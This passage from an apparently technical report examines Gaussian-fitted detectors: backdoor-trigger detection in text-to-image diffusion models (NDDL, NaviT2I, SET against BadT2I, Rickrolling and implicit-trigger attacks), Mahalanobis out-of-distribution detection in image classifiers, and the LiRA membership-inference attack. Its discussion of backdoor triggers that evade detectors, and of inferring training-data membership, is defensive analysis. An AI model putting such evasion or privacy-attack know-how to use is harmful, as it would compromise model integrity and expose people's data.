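| STEBA ("A Object:") | 80.4% | 89.6% | 97.0% | 96.8% |

NDDL's advantage over STEDF is small except on STEBA. On Stable Diffusion v3.5, which uses a transformer instead of the older network design, NDDL's AUROC against Rickrolling was 92.7% and NaviT2I's was 82.5%.

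The paper calls m a balance weight and gives no value for it, so readers cannot tell which FPR the threshold was meant to produce. But an accuracy of 99.0% on BadT2I means at most 20 errors among 2,000 prompts, half of them benign, so the FPR was at most 2%. If the Gaussian fits, m was probably around 2 or higher. A value of 1.2 is very unlikely, since it would produce about 115 false alarms. The 20 errors could all be false alarms or all be misses, and the difference would matter a great deal to an operator.

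The AUROCs are also unusually close to the accuracies, mostly within a point, for both strong and weak detectors. On BadT2I, UFID had an accuracy of 71.5% and an AUROC of 71.4%. Under the binormal model with equal standard deviations, the best possible accuracy at that AUROC is only about 66%. Calculating AUROC from the yes-or-no decisions rather than the scores could produce nearly equal figures, but on a balanced test they would be identical, and here they differ slightly. The paper does not explain the pattern. Without an explanation, its AUROCs are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work at other thresholds.

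NaviT2I's results also differ between papers. Its AUROC on Rickrolling was above 99% in Zhai and colleagues' tests but 89.1% in Li and colleagues'. On EvilEdit, it was 85.5% in the first paper and 95.5% in the second. The two papers used different prompts and versions of Stable Diffusion, and perhaps different thresholds. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.3% for NaviT2I on BadT2I, but the highest accuracy possible at an FPR of 11.5% is 94.2%.

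They also used BadT2I to test which parts of NDDL matter. The AUROC was between 59.5% and 62.9% with attention, latent or noise statistics alone, and 99.2% with all three. Combining three independent Gaussian signals of that strength would give only about 70%, so the gain must come largely from relations between the three sources, for example if a backdoor changes the latent in a way that the attention weights would not predict. That is plausible, but a jump this large needs replication.

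NDDL detected triggered prompts best at the middle steps of generation and worst at the early steps, whereas NaviT2I uses only the first step. The two findings are compatible because NaviT2I measures the effect of removing a word, while NDDL measures departures from a predicted path, which may take several steps to build up. A user with only benign prompts could not have found the best steps for NDDL, because comparing them requires triggered prompts.

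### Should the largest error be Gaussian?

A threshold set m standard deviations above the benign mean probably doesn't achieve its nominal false positive rate (FPR), and using the maximum as the score is only part of the reason. If the score is the largest of three independent Gaussian window averages, as it would be with five-step windows covering steps 16 to 30, the achieved FPR at m = 3 would be 0.30% instead of 0.13%. With ten windows, enough to cover all 50 steps, it would be 0.48%. At m = 2, the rates for three and ten windows would be 2.9% and 3.3%, compared with a nominal 2.3%.

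Squaring the errors can cause a larger problem. If the window average behaved like the sum of ten independent squared Gaussian errors, it would follow a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which is skewed to the right. A single window would then exceed its mean by more than three standard deviations 0.93% of the time, seven times the nominal rate. NDDL averages over many more than ten numbers, which would make the scores nearly Gaussian if the errors were independent. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual benign prompt could be hard to predict at every step and in many statistics at once. Taking logarithms before the fit might reduce the skew.

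The 1,000 benign test prompts are enough for a rough check of the FPR at m = 2. If the true rate is 2.3%, the number of false alarms should usually fall between 14 and 32. At m = 3, a true rate of 0.13% would produce 1.3 false alarms on average, with a 26% chance of none. By the rule of three, zero false alarms would still be consistent with an FPR of 0.3%. The sample is therefore large enough to reveal a bad failure, such as the 15 false alarms expected from the log-normal scores in the first table, but too small to confirm a rate of 0.13%. Even 10,000 benign prompts would produce only about 13 false alarms at that rate.

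### Triggers that read like ordinary text

Li and colleagues tested NDDL only on attacks whose trigger is a fixed character, phrase or sentence. An implicit trigger works through the wording or style of a whole prompt, so there may be no single word to find. Zhai and colleagues tried to build one by training a model to respond to Bible-style prompts. The backdoor activated on only 28.5% of the prompts meant to trigger it and on 16.3% of benign ones, so they did not count it as a successful attack. They left more sophisticated versions to future work.

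*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports that such attacks now succeed. It describes an attack called IBA that embeds its trigger in natural, plausible sentences and leaves few traces in the model's internal activity. Existing detectors had a substantially lower AUROC on IBA than their average on four attacks with explicit triggers. Zhai and colleagues' results show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with NaviT2I's AUROC falling from 97.0% to 89.7% when BadT2I used a sentence instead of one character.

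Calibration on benign prompts cannot reveal this weakness, because replacing an explicit trigger with an implicit one need not change the benign scores.

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* proposes a detector called SET, which perturbs the model's cross-attention. Cross-attention normally computes softmax(S)V, where S holds the attention scores between image regions and words, and V holds the information that the words contribute. SET multiplies S by a factor λ and records how far softmax(λS)V moves from the original result. It repeats this for several values of λ, across layers and denoising steps. Benign prompts usually produce small, smooth shifts, while triggered prompts produce larger and often irregular ones.

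The direction of the difference varies between attacks, so a one-sided threshold on a single raw shift could miss some of them. SET instead learns a compact region around the benign responses and flags prompts that fall too far outside it. This avoids assuming a Gaussian score and choosing m, but estimating the FPR still requires testing the learned boundary on new benign prompts. The paper reports average gains over the best rival of 9.1% in AUROC and 6.5% in accuracy, with especially large gains on implicit triggers, but these averages don't give the detection rate at a low FPR.

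### A Gaussian fitted to 518 groups of prompts

The same limit on sample size applies when the detector scores groups of prompts instead of single prompts. A language-model detector from September 2026 fits a Gaussian to the scores of 518 benign groups. Under that fit, a benign group has about a 0.05% chance of scoring above a z-value of 3.27. The expected number of such groups among the 518 is 0.28, and there is a 76% chance of seeing none. If the scores instead follow the Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the tail probability is 0.42%, about eight times as large, but there is still a 12% chance of seeing none. By the rule of three, 518 benign groups without a false alarm show only that the FPR is below about 0.6%. Confirming a rate of 0.05% by counting would take about 5,600 benign groups without a false alarm.

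## Image classifiers: Gaussians fitted to internal features

Most of the detectors so far reduce each input to one number before using a Gaussian. In an image classifier, the layer before the output represents each image as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features. A multivariate Gaussian can describe how the features of benign images vary together, so a detector can flag an image whose features are each ordinary but form an unusual combination. However, an error in the fit can now rank images in the wrong order, which changes AUROC, as well as misplace the threshold.

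### The distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), introduced the version that most later work builds on. It uses a trained classifier and its training images. Let f(x) be the feature vector of image x. For each class c, the builder averages the feature vectors of its training images to get the class mean μ_c. One covariance matrix Σ serves all classes. It is the average of (f(xᵢ) − μ_c)(f(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images, where c is the class of image i. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new image from class c is

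D_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and the score is the distance to the nearest class, min_c D_c(x). Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front and treat the result as a confidence.

The score follows from the Gaussian density. With d features, the log-density of x under the Gaussian for class c is

ln p(f(x) | c) = −½ [ D_c(x) + ln det Σ + d ln 2π ]

The last two terms are the same for every class and every image, so the image farthest from its nearest class also has the lowest density under its best-fitting class.

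Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian by its link to the softmax function. If the features of each class follow Gaussians with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. They also found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest distance was about as accurate as using the softmax. This is good evidence that the means and the covariance separate the classes. However, compact clusters of many other shapes would produce the same labels, so the result only weakly supports the claim that the features are Gaussian.

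Two additions improved detection a great deal. The first changes the pixels slightly to reduce the distance to the nearest class, then measures the distance. The second computes distances at several layers and takes a weighted sum. The results below are for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers from SVHN. Lee and colleagues count benign images as positive, so their true negative rate at a 95% TPR is the TPR at a 5% FPR in this report.

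| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 89.9% | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 93.9% | 54.5% |
| With changed pixels | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| With several layers | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| With both | 99.1% | 96.4% |

The plain distance beat the softmax baseline and lost to ODIN. The additions require tuning, and for these results Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 benign images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset being tested. Someone with only benign images could not do that, so the last-layer row most fairly shows what a fit to benign data achieves alone. Lee and colleagues also tried tuning with adversarial images in place of the OOD images.

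### How covariance changes the ranking

Suppose there are two features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in benign images, and their correlation is 0.8. Image A has features (2, 2) and image B has (1, −1). A is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance. But benign images often have two high features together, and rarely have one high and one low:

D(A) = (4 − 2 · 0.8 · 4 + 4) / (1 − 0.8²) = 4.4

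D(B) = (1 + 2 · 0.8 · 1 + 1) / (1 − 0.8²) = 10

About 11% of benign images would be at least as far out as A, and only 0.7% as far out as B.

If the builder estimates the correlation as 0.5 instead of 0.8, D(A) becomes 5.3 and D(B) becomes 4, so A now looks more anomalous than B. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the error reverses the order of the two images. But with a single score and a one-sided rule, a wrong standard deviation doesn't change the order of the images.

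Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, rewrite the distance in a way that shows where such errors do most damage. The covariance matrix has d perpendicular directions of variation (its eigenvectors), and benign features have variance λᵢ along direction i. If aᵢ is the squared deviation of the image along that direction, then

D = a₁/λ₁ + a₂/λ₂ + … + a_d/λ_d

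In the example, the variance is 1.8 along the direction in which both features rise together and 0.2 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls, so a deviation in the second direction counts nine times as much as an equal deviation in the first. In real classifiers, the features have very small variances along many directions. Estimates of the smallest variances from limited samples tend to be too low, which gives those directions too much weight.

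### Shared covariance, separate covariances and mixtures

Using a shared covariance assumes that every class spreads out in the same way. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) that a softmax output does not imply this. When they trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the two clusters of outputs had visibly different shapes. They add that the argument from the softmax applies only to the last layer.

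They compared a shared covariance with a separate covariance for each class and with a Gaussian mixture for each class. With separate covariances, ln det Σ_c differs between classes, so it has to stay in the score. For example, a single feature might have a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in another. If an image lies 1.5 of the narrow class's standard deviations from that class's mean and 1 of the wide class's from its mean, the wide class is nearer in Mahalanobis distance. But the image has a higher density under the narrow class, because the wide class spreads its probability more thinly.

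The table gives AUROCs for the last layer and for the innermost of the three layers that Ahuja and colleagues tested.

| Benign data (network) and OOD data | Last layer: shared | Separate | Mixture | Inner layer: shared | Separate | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clothing | 92.1% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 89.0% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, letters | 91.9% | 93.2% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
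| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), SVHN | 90.0% | 93.1% | 94.2% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), LSUN | 79.8% | 80.8% | 78.2% | 84.3% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (DenseNet), SVHN | 77.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% | 51.1% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (DenseNet), LSUN | 64.8% | 69.9% | 69.5% | 74.8% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

Averaged over these six pairs, separate covariances raised AUROC by 1.4 points at the last layer and 7.3 at the inner one. This agrees with the objection, although more than half of the inner-layer gain comes from one result, DenseNet on SVHN. A more flexible density can fit benign images more closely and still be worse at ranking anomalies. The mixture, the most flexible of the three, was no better than separate covariances overall, and on ResNet with LSUN it was nearly nine points worse than the shared covariance at the inner layer.

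The main practical advantage of a shared covariance matrix, as Ahuja and colleagues point out, is that it can be estimated from the images of all classes together. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse, which leaves the Mahalanobis distance undefined. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes with about 1,200 training images each, while the last layer of ResNet-50, a common network, has 2,048 features. Each class can therefore have its own covariance matrix only if the number of features is reduced first. Ahuja and colleagues did this by averaging neighbouring values and by principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions with the most variance. They kept 99.5% of the variance, sometimes with a tenth of the features. The Mahalanobis distance would have given the discarded directions the most weight, so this step may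 also explain some of the differences between detectors.

### The chi-squared check

If the d features of a class follow a multivariate Gaussian, their squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d. This is because a change of coordinates turns the features into d independent standard Gaussians, and the squared distance is the sum of their squares. For 2,048 features, the mean is 2,048, the standard deviation is 64, and 1% of benign images should have a squared distance above about 2,200.

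The average squared distance of the training images from their own class means is exactly d whatever the shape of the data, because Σ comes from the same images, so checking this average is useless. The builder has to compare the spread and upper tail of the squared distances with those of the chi-squared distribution, for instance with a quantile plot, preferably on new benign images. The detector's score also takes the smallest distance over all classes, so it can fall slightly below the distance from the true class.

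In many dimensions, the check is very sensitive to the lengths of the feature vectors. Suppose each benign vector deviates from its class mean by a Gaussian draw times a random factor whose square has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The covariance is unchanged, but the standard deviation of the squared distance rises from 64 to about 415. More than a third of benign images then exceed the threshold of 2,200, instead of 1%.

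Studies of real features suggest departures of this kind. Janiak and colleagues write that the lengths of feature vectors can vary substantially between images and that this variation can dominate the covariance estimate. The zeros and ones of Ahuja and colleagues show that covariances can also differ between classes. A failed check need not ruin the false positive rate, because builders usually set the threshold by rank. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe the usual choice as the distance that accepts 95% of benign validation images. However, the detector still ranks images less accurately. In the example with 2,048 features, the AUROC for an anomaly that adds 200 to the expected squared distance is about 98% if the features are Gaussian and about 63% if the random factor is present.

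### Three repairs

Relative Mahalanobis, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares each class with a background. The builder fits one more Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all benign features regardless of class, and subtracts the distance D₀ under that Gaussian:

score = min_c D_c(x) − D₀(x)

Apart from a constant, this is −2 times the logarithm of a likelihood ratio in which the background Gaussian replaces the unknown density of anomalies. The background covariance is the sum of the covariance within classes and the covariance of the class means. Once the features are rescaled so that Σ is the identity matrix, any direction in which all class means coincide adds the same amount to both distances, and the subtraction cancels it. The ten class means of CIFAR-10 differ in at most nine directions, so the relative distance ignores all the others. This helps if those other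 directions contain mostly irrelevant variation, but it also hides any anomaly that is unusual only there.

Janiak and colleagues found that the relative distance beat the standard one in most of their settings. The gains were largest for networks trained on a bigger image collection and never adjusted to ImageNet, the benign dataset in their tests.

The second repair addresses the varying lengths. In Mahalanobis++, Müller and Hein (2025) divide each feature vector by its length before they fit the means and the covariance:

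φ̂(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector f(x) by its length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). According to Kim and Yoon, this brings the features closer to the Gaussian assumption. However, the detector can no longer detect an image whose feature vector is unusual only in length. Janiak and colleagues therefore divide by ‖f(x)‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++, and β = 0.5 turns a length of 16 into 4. They choose β from benign features.

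MahaVar, Kim and Yoon's own method, adds a term for the distances to the other classes:

score = min_c D_c − α · Var_c(D_c)

Here D_c is the distance after length normalisation, and Var_c is the variance of an image's distances across classes. A benign image should be close to one class and far from all others, which makes the variance large. Suppose there are four classes and α is 0.05. A benign image with distances 10, 50, 50 and 50 has a variance of 300 and a score of −5. An OOD image with distances 10, 20, 20 and 20 could not be separated from it by the distance to the nearest class alone, but it has a variance of 19 and a score of 9.

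The table gives Kim and Yoon's results, averaged over OOD datasets and, for ImageNet, also over three networks. The TPRs are at a 5% FPR and were converted from FPR95.

| Detector | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet TPR | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 TPR | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 80.2% | 37.1% | 88.1% | 33.5% | 66.9% | 9.3% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.8% | 52.6% | 90.8% | 50.4% | 82.8% | 29.7% |
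| MahaVar | 88.6% | 55.3% | 91.1% | 54.4% | 83.8% | 32.0% |

Normalising the length accounts for most of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, it tripled the share of OOD images caught. The variance term adds less and is a poor score on its own, with an AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet. But adding it without normalisation raised the ImageNet AUROC from 80.2% to 86.8%, so the two fixes seem to correct partly the same fault.

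MahaVar also no longer uses only benign data, because Kim and Yoon tuned α on validation sets that include OOD images. For ResNet-50, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. A variant that uses a ratio and has no α did about as well on that network, with an AUROC of 88.4% compared with 88.2% for the tuned version. The variant is a better starting point for someone without OOD images.

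### Which classifiers suit the distance

The same formula can work much better on one network than on another. Janiak and colleagues tested many pretrained networks with ImageNet as the benign data. With β chosen from benign features, the distance missed 45.5% of OOD images at a 5% FPR on a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, and 25.3% on a larger one with more pretraining. Accuracy at classifying benign images was a poor guide to detection, since networks that were more than ten points more accurate than others often detected OOD images no better.

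They also examined which directions of the feature space were useful for detection. Some networks needed only a few directions with large variance to reach their best result, while others needed nearly all directions. One transformer detected OOD images mainly through the directions with the smallest variance, so discarding those would remove most of its ability to detect them. A larger gap between the average benign and OOD distances did not reliably mean fewer missed OOD images.

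Their best predictor is the product of two quantities computable from benign images. The first is the local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which features vary among close neighbours. The second is how steeply the within-class variances fall from the largest direction to the smallest. Networks with a smaller product tended to miss fewer OOD images, with both the standard distance and its variants. Because this is a correlation across networks, it is more useful for choosing a network than for guaranteeing a detection rate on a particular kind of anomaly.

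Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, reach a similar conclusion with different measurements. They use neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to cluster each class's features around their mean and space the class means evenly. Scores based on class means and class boundaries did better where collapse was stronger. On convolutional networks, scores based on the classifier's margin between classes did best on OOD images similar to the benign ones, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the images became less similar. They judged detectors by the errors that remain among accepted inputs, so their rankings may differ from rankings by AUROC.

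They then trained a model to shortlist detectors using eight measurements of collapse. They trained it on one type of convolutional network and tested it on another, without using any OOD data from the new network. Measured against the best available detector, the best one on the shortlist had 55% to 80% less excess error than the strongest fixed choice. This is a more demanding test than a correlation, but both networks were convolutional, and the comparison uses only the best detector on the shortlist, which a user would still have to identify.

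MahaVar also depends on collapse. A thousand class means can be evenly spread only in a space of at least 999 dimensions, and ViT-B, one of Kim and Yoon's three networks, has 768 features. The variance term raised AUROC by 0.3 points on ViT-B and by 1.2 points on each of the other two networks. ASH-S, which removes small activations and rescales the rest, depends even more on the network. It was among the best detectors on ResNet-50, but its AUROC was about 23% on both transformers.

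### A filter that makes anomalies look more normal

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, found that the Mahalanobis distance itself had an AUROC far below 50%. They tested two classifiers of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One labels recordings from the TUAB dataset as normal or abnormal, and the other diagnoses dementia from recordings in CAUEEG, a second hospital dataset. Bomatter and Gouk made OOD versions of the test recordings by altering them in controlled ways, then measured the distance to the nearest class as Lee and colleagues do.

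| Alteration | AUROC, TUAB | AUROC, CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|
| All channels shuffled | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| Different reference electrode (Cz) | 85.1% | 92.5% |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 54.1% | 51.9% |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz weakened | 34.8% | 26.3% |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 28.5% | 15.3% |

With low frequencies weakened, recordings were usually closer to their nearest class than unaltered ones, and strengthening the filter made detection worse.

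One possible explanation is that slow activity varies a lot between recordings, and removing it moves the features towards a class mean. The Gaussian density is highest at the mean, so the detector scores such inputs as extremely normal. But when there are many features, benign inputs hardly ever lie near the mean. With 2,048 features, nearly all squared distances should fall between about 1,850 and 2,250. A squared distance of 500 would be as strange as one of 5,000, and a two-sided rule would flag both.

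Bomatter and Gouk tested generative models that estimate how likely a whole recording is, and found that a two-sided rule can help but does not always work well. When they weakened frequencies above 15 Hz in TUAB recordings, scoring by low likelihood gave an AUROC of 1.6%, while scoring by distance from the typical likelihood in either direction gave 97.5%. When they weakened frequencies below 8 Hz, switching to the two-sided score raised AUROC only from 36.7% to 54.6%. A method called SITN, which uses a generative model to turn each recording back into noise and tests whether the noise looks Gaussian, reached 87.2% in the below-8 Hz test. They set SITN's threshold on benign validation data for a nominal FPR of 1%, and it rejected 1.5% of benign test recordings.

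### Same AUROC, different detection rates on CIFAR-10

Kim and Yoon's CIFAR-10 results are a clear example of the disagreement between AUROC and detection at a fixed false positive rate. Four of the detectors below work as follows. KNN measures the distance to the closest training images in feature space. The energy score is −ln Σ exp(fᵢ), where the fᵢ are the classifier's raw outputs. The largest-output score uses only the highest fᵢ. ViM combines the raw outputs with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of benign variation.

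| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 91.8% | 54.3% |
| MahaVar | 91.1% | 54.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8% | 50.4% |
| Energy | 90.1% | 60.2% |
| ViM | 90.1% | 42.5% |
| Largest raw output | 90.0% | 59.9% |
| Softmax baseline | 89.9% | 48.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.1% | 33.5% |

Among the 17 detectors compared, KNN ranked first by AUROC but ninth by TPR, while Energy ranked eighth by AUROC and first by TPR. ViM's TPR is 17 points lower than that of the largest raw output, but their AUROCs differ by less than a tenth of a point because ViM does better at higher false positive rates, where few users would set the threshold. On ImageNet, KNN's AUROC was three points higher than the original Mahalanobis distance's, but its TPR was about the same (36.9% versus 37.1%).

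These figures are averages over several OOD datasets, and the detectors' ranking can change from one dataset to the next. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that no detector was best on every dataset in their benchmark.

### From a 5% false positive rate to 0.1%

A 5% false positive rate is the strictest setting that most image benchmarks report. It is too high for many uses, and the TPR at 5% does not determine the TPR at 0.1%.

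Under the binormal model, detectors that catch the same share of anomalies at a 5% FPR can catch very different shares at a lower FPR. If three detectors each catch 60% at a 5% FPR, and the standard deviations of their anomalous scores are 0.5, 1 and 3 times those of their benign scores, they catch 0.4%, 12% and 41% at a 0.1% FPR. The first catches so few because most of its anomalous scores lie between the two thresholds.

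Standard test sets are also too small to measure low FPRs well. Zhang and colleagues use 9,000 benign test images for CIFAR-10 and 45,000 for ImageNet. At a 5% FPR, 450 and 2,250 of these images lie above the threshold, respectively, but at 0.1% only nine and 45 do. If nine of the 9,000 images exceed a threshold, its true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.19%. A few mislabelled or odd photographs could therefore shift the threshold and change the measured TPR.

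### Retraining the classifier reorders the detectors

Even at a 5% FPR, the ranking of detectors depends on details that researchers often treat as minor. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained the same classifiers repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. They compared seven detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, KNN, energy and two versions of the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of points around an image with the density around its neighbours.

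Changing only the random seed of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 barely affected its accuracy, which averaged 92.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. At a 5% FPR, the Mahalanobis distance detected an average of 26% of SVHN images, but its best and worst runs differed by 40 points. It ranked between second and sixth among the seven detectors, depending on the run. One version of LOF came first in some runs and last in others.

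Data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, had an even larger effect. The next table shows TPRs at a 5% FPR for the same pair of datasets.

| Augmentation | Classifier accuracy | Mahalanobis | Energy | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 26.4% | 15.7% | LOF, 39.9% |
| Shifts and rotations | 94.8% | 47.1% | 55.5% | Energy, 55.5% |
| Blanked-out patches | 89.3% | 5.9% | 32.0% | Largest raw output, 32.1% |
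| Changed colours | 88.0% | 15.6% | 23.0% | LOF, 54.3% |
| Cropping and padding | 94.0% | 43.0% | 62.2% | Energy, 62.2% |
| Blended pairs of images (MixUp) | 89.4% | 55.9% | 3.7% | Mahalanobis, 55.9% |

The classifiers trained with blanked-out patches and with MixUp were almost equally accurate. The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the seven detectors on the MixUp classifier but second to last on the one trained with blanked-out patches. Energy was the worst on the MixUp classifier but within 0.2 points of the best on the other. A researcher who trained only one of these classifiers could therefore favor either detector, depending on the training method.

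Szyc and colleagues also tested a fixed classifier on different random samples of OOD images, and the ranking hardly changed. The instability therefore comes from the trained network, and a larger OOD test set would not remove it. The remedy is to repeat the comparison on several independently trained networks. In Kim and Yoon's ImageNet results, MahaVar beat Mahalanobis++ on all three networks, which is more convincing than a gain of the same size on one network. Still, its advantage of about one point in AUROC is small compared with the differences a new seed can cause. Szyc and colleagues found steadier rankings with CIFAR-100 images, which are more like CIFAR-10 images than house numbers are, but the Mahalanobis distance detected only 14% of them on average, compared with 40% for energy.

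## Membership inference: a Gaussian for each example's confidence

Retraining a classifier also changes how confident it is about each image. Membership inference attacks use this variation to work out whether an example was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on patients with one disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data has learned that person's diagnosis. Developers also run these attacks on their own models to measure how much the models leak about their training data.

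Membership inference tests whether an example was in a model's training data. The offline version of the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), does this with the same test as the earlier detectors. It fits a Gaussian to the confidence that models not trained on an example give it, then flags the example as a member if the target model's confidence is improbably high under that fit. The benign scores therefore come from many models on one example, instead of one model on many examples. This is not OOD detection, because members and non-members usually come from the same distribution. A true positive is a member that the attack flags, and a false positive is a non-member that it flags.

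### One threshold for all examples

The simplest attack uses the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. Training lowers the loss on members, so the attack flags every example whose loss is below a threshold. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early attacks used the same threshold for all examples, and that calibrating it to each example helps greatly.

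A low loss is weak evidence of membership because many examples are easy enough that a good model has a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 25,000 images and kept another 25,000 as non-members. A single loss threshold classified 60% of the images correctly. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, slightly worse than guessing. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member, so the attack could confidently identify non-members but not the members an attacker is looking for.

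### The logit transform

LiRA does not fit its Gaussian to p itself. It first applies the logit transform:

φ(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

| Confidence p | Loss −ln p | φ(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.0101 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 6.91 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

Confidence cannot exceed 1, and for an easy image most models come close to that limit. A Gaussian with mean 0.98 and standard deviation 0.02 would put 16% of models above 100% confidence. The loss has a similar limit at zero. The logit has no limit in either direction and spreads out the values near 1, so 99% and 99.99% are as far apart as 50% and 99%. For a softmax classifier with raw outputs fⱼ and correct class y, it equals

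φ = f_y − ln Σ_{j≠y} exp(fⱼ)

which is roughly the margin by which the correct class beats the others.

Carlini and colleagues compared histograms of confidence, loss and logit, and found that only the logit was close to Gaussian for both members and non-members. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes the Gaussian as an assumption that made the algorithm practical.

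The transform also improved the attack. In a version that compares each example's score with its average score among models not trained on it, replacing the loss with the logit raised the TPR at a 0.1% FPR from 1.3% to 4.7%. This is good evidence that the logit is a better score than the loss, but weaker evidence that its tail is Gaussian. Carlini and colleagues took their thresholds from the measured ROC curve, so errors in the Gaussian's tail probabilities would not have made the reported FPR wrong.

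### The offline attack

The attacker trains a number of "shadow models", which imitate the target model, on random datasets that do not contain the example. Each shadow model gives the example a confidence, and the attacker computes the mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out of the logits. If the target model's logit is φ_obs, the one-sided tail probability is

P(Z > φ_obs) = 1 − Φ( (φ_obs − μ_out) / σ_out )

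A small value suggests that the example is a member.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat in an odd pose. The shadow models' logits for it have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a typical model gives the right label a probability of 50%. The target model gives it 97%, a logit of 3.48. The Gaussian's tail probability above 3.48 is 0.025%, so only about one in 4,000 models not trained on the photograph should be this confident.

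The second photograph is an ordinary picture of a truck, and its Gaussian has mean 7 and standard deviation 1.5. The target model's confidence is 99.9%, a logit of 6.91, which is slightly below the mean and has a tail probability of 52%. A single threshold on confidence would pick the truck as more likely to be a training member, while LiRA flags the cat.

Every additional benign score requires training another model, so fitting a Gaussian instead of counting saves more computation here than in the earlier cases. The tail is also harder to check, because no one is likely to train thousands of extra models to see how often the fit fails for one photograph.

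### The online attack

The online version also trains shadow models on datasets that do contain the example, and fits a second Gaussian to their logits. Its score is the likelihood ratio

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N(φ; μ, σ²) is the Gaussian density. Unlike a detector of unknown anomalies, the attacker can produce positive examples at will, by training on the example, and so can estimate the density that the Neyman–Pearson test needs.

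Suppose that models trained on the cat photograph have a mean logit of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The target's logit of 3.48 is then 366 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. Suppose also that a blurred photograph of a dog has the same benign mean and standard deviation as the cat, but training on it hardly changes the logit, so the member mean is only 0.5. If the target's logit for the dog is also 3.48, the offline attack assigns it the same tail probability, 0.025%. But the likelihood ratio is only 5, because such a high logit would be unusual for a member too.

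The price is that the attacker has to train new models for every new batch of examples. Carlini and colleagues found that the offline attack's TPR at a 0.1% FPR was at most 20% lower than the online attack's, in relative terms, with the same number of shadow models. They also added the parts of both attacks one at a time on CIFAR-10:

| Part added | Offline, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Online, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
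|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the loss | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A threshold for each example | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Logit transform | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Gaussian fit | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Several versions of each image | 7.1% | 8.4% |

The Gaussian fit nearly tripled the online attack's TPR but added nothing to the offline attack's. The offline attack's gain came from subtracting each example's mean, and also accounting for the example's standard deviation made no visible difference. For the last row, the attack also queried the target model on mirrored and shifted copies of the image. Two copies gave most of the improvement from this, and 18 worked as well as 162.

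### The case for very low false positive rates

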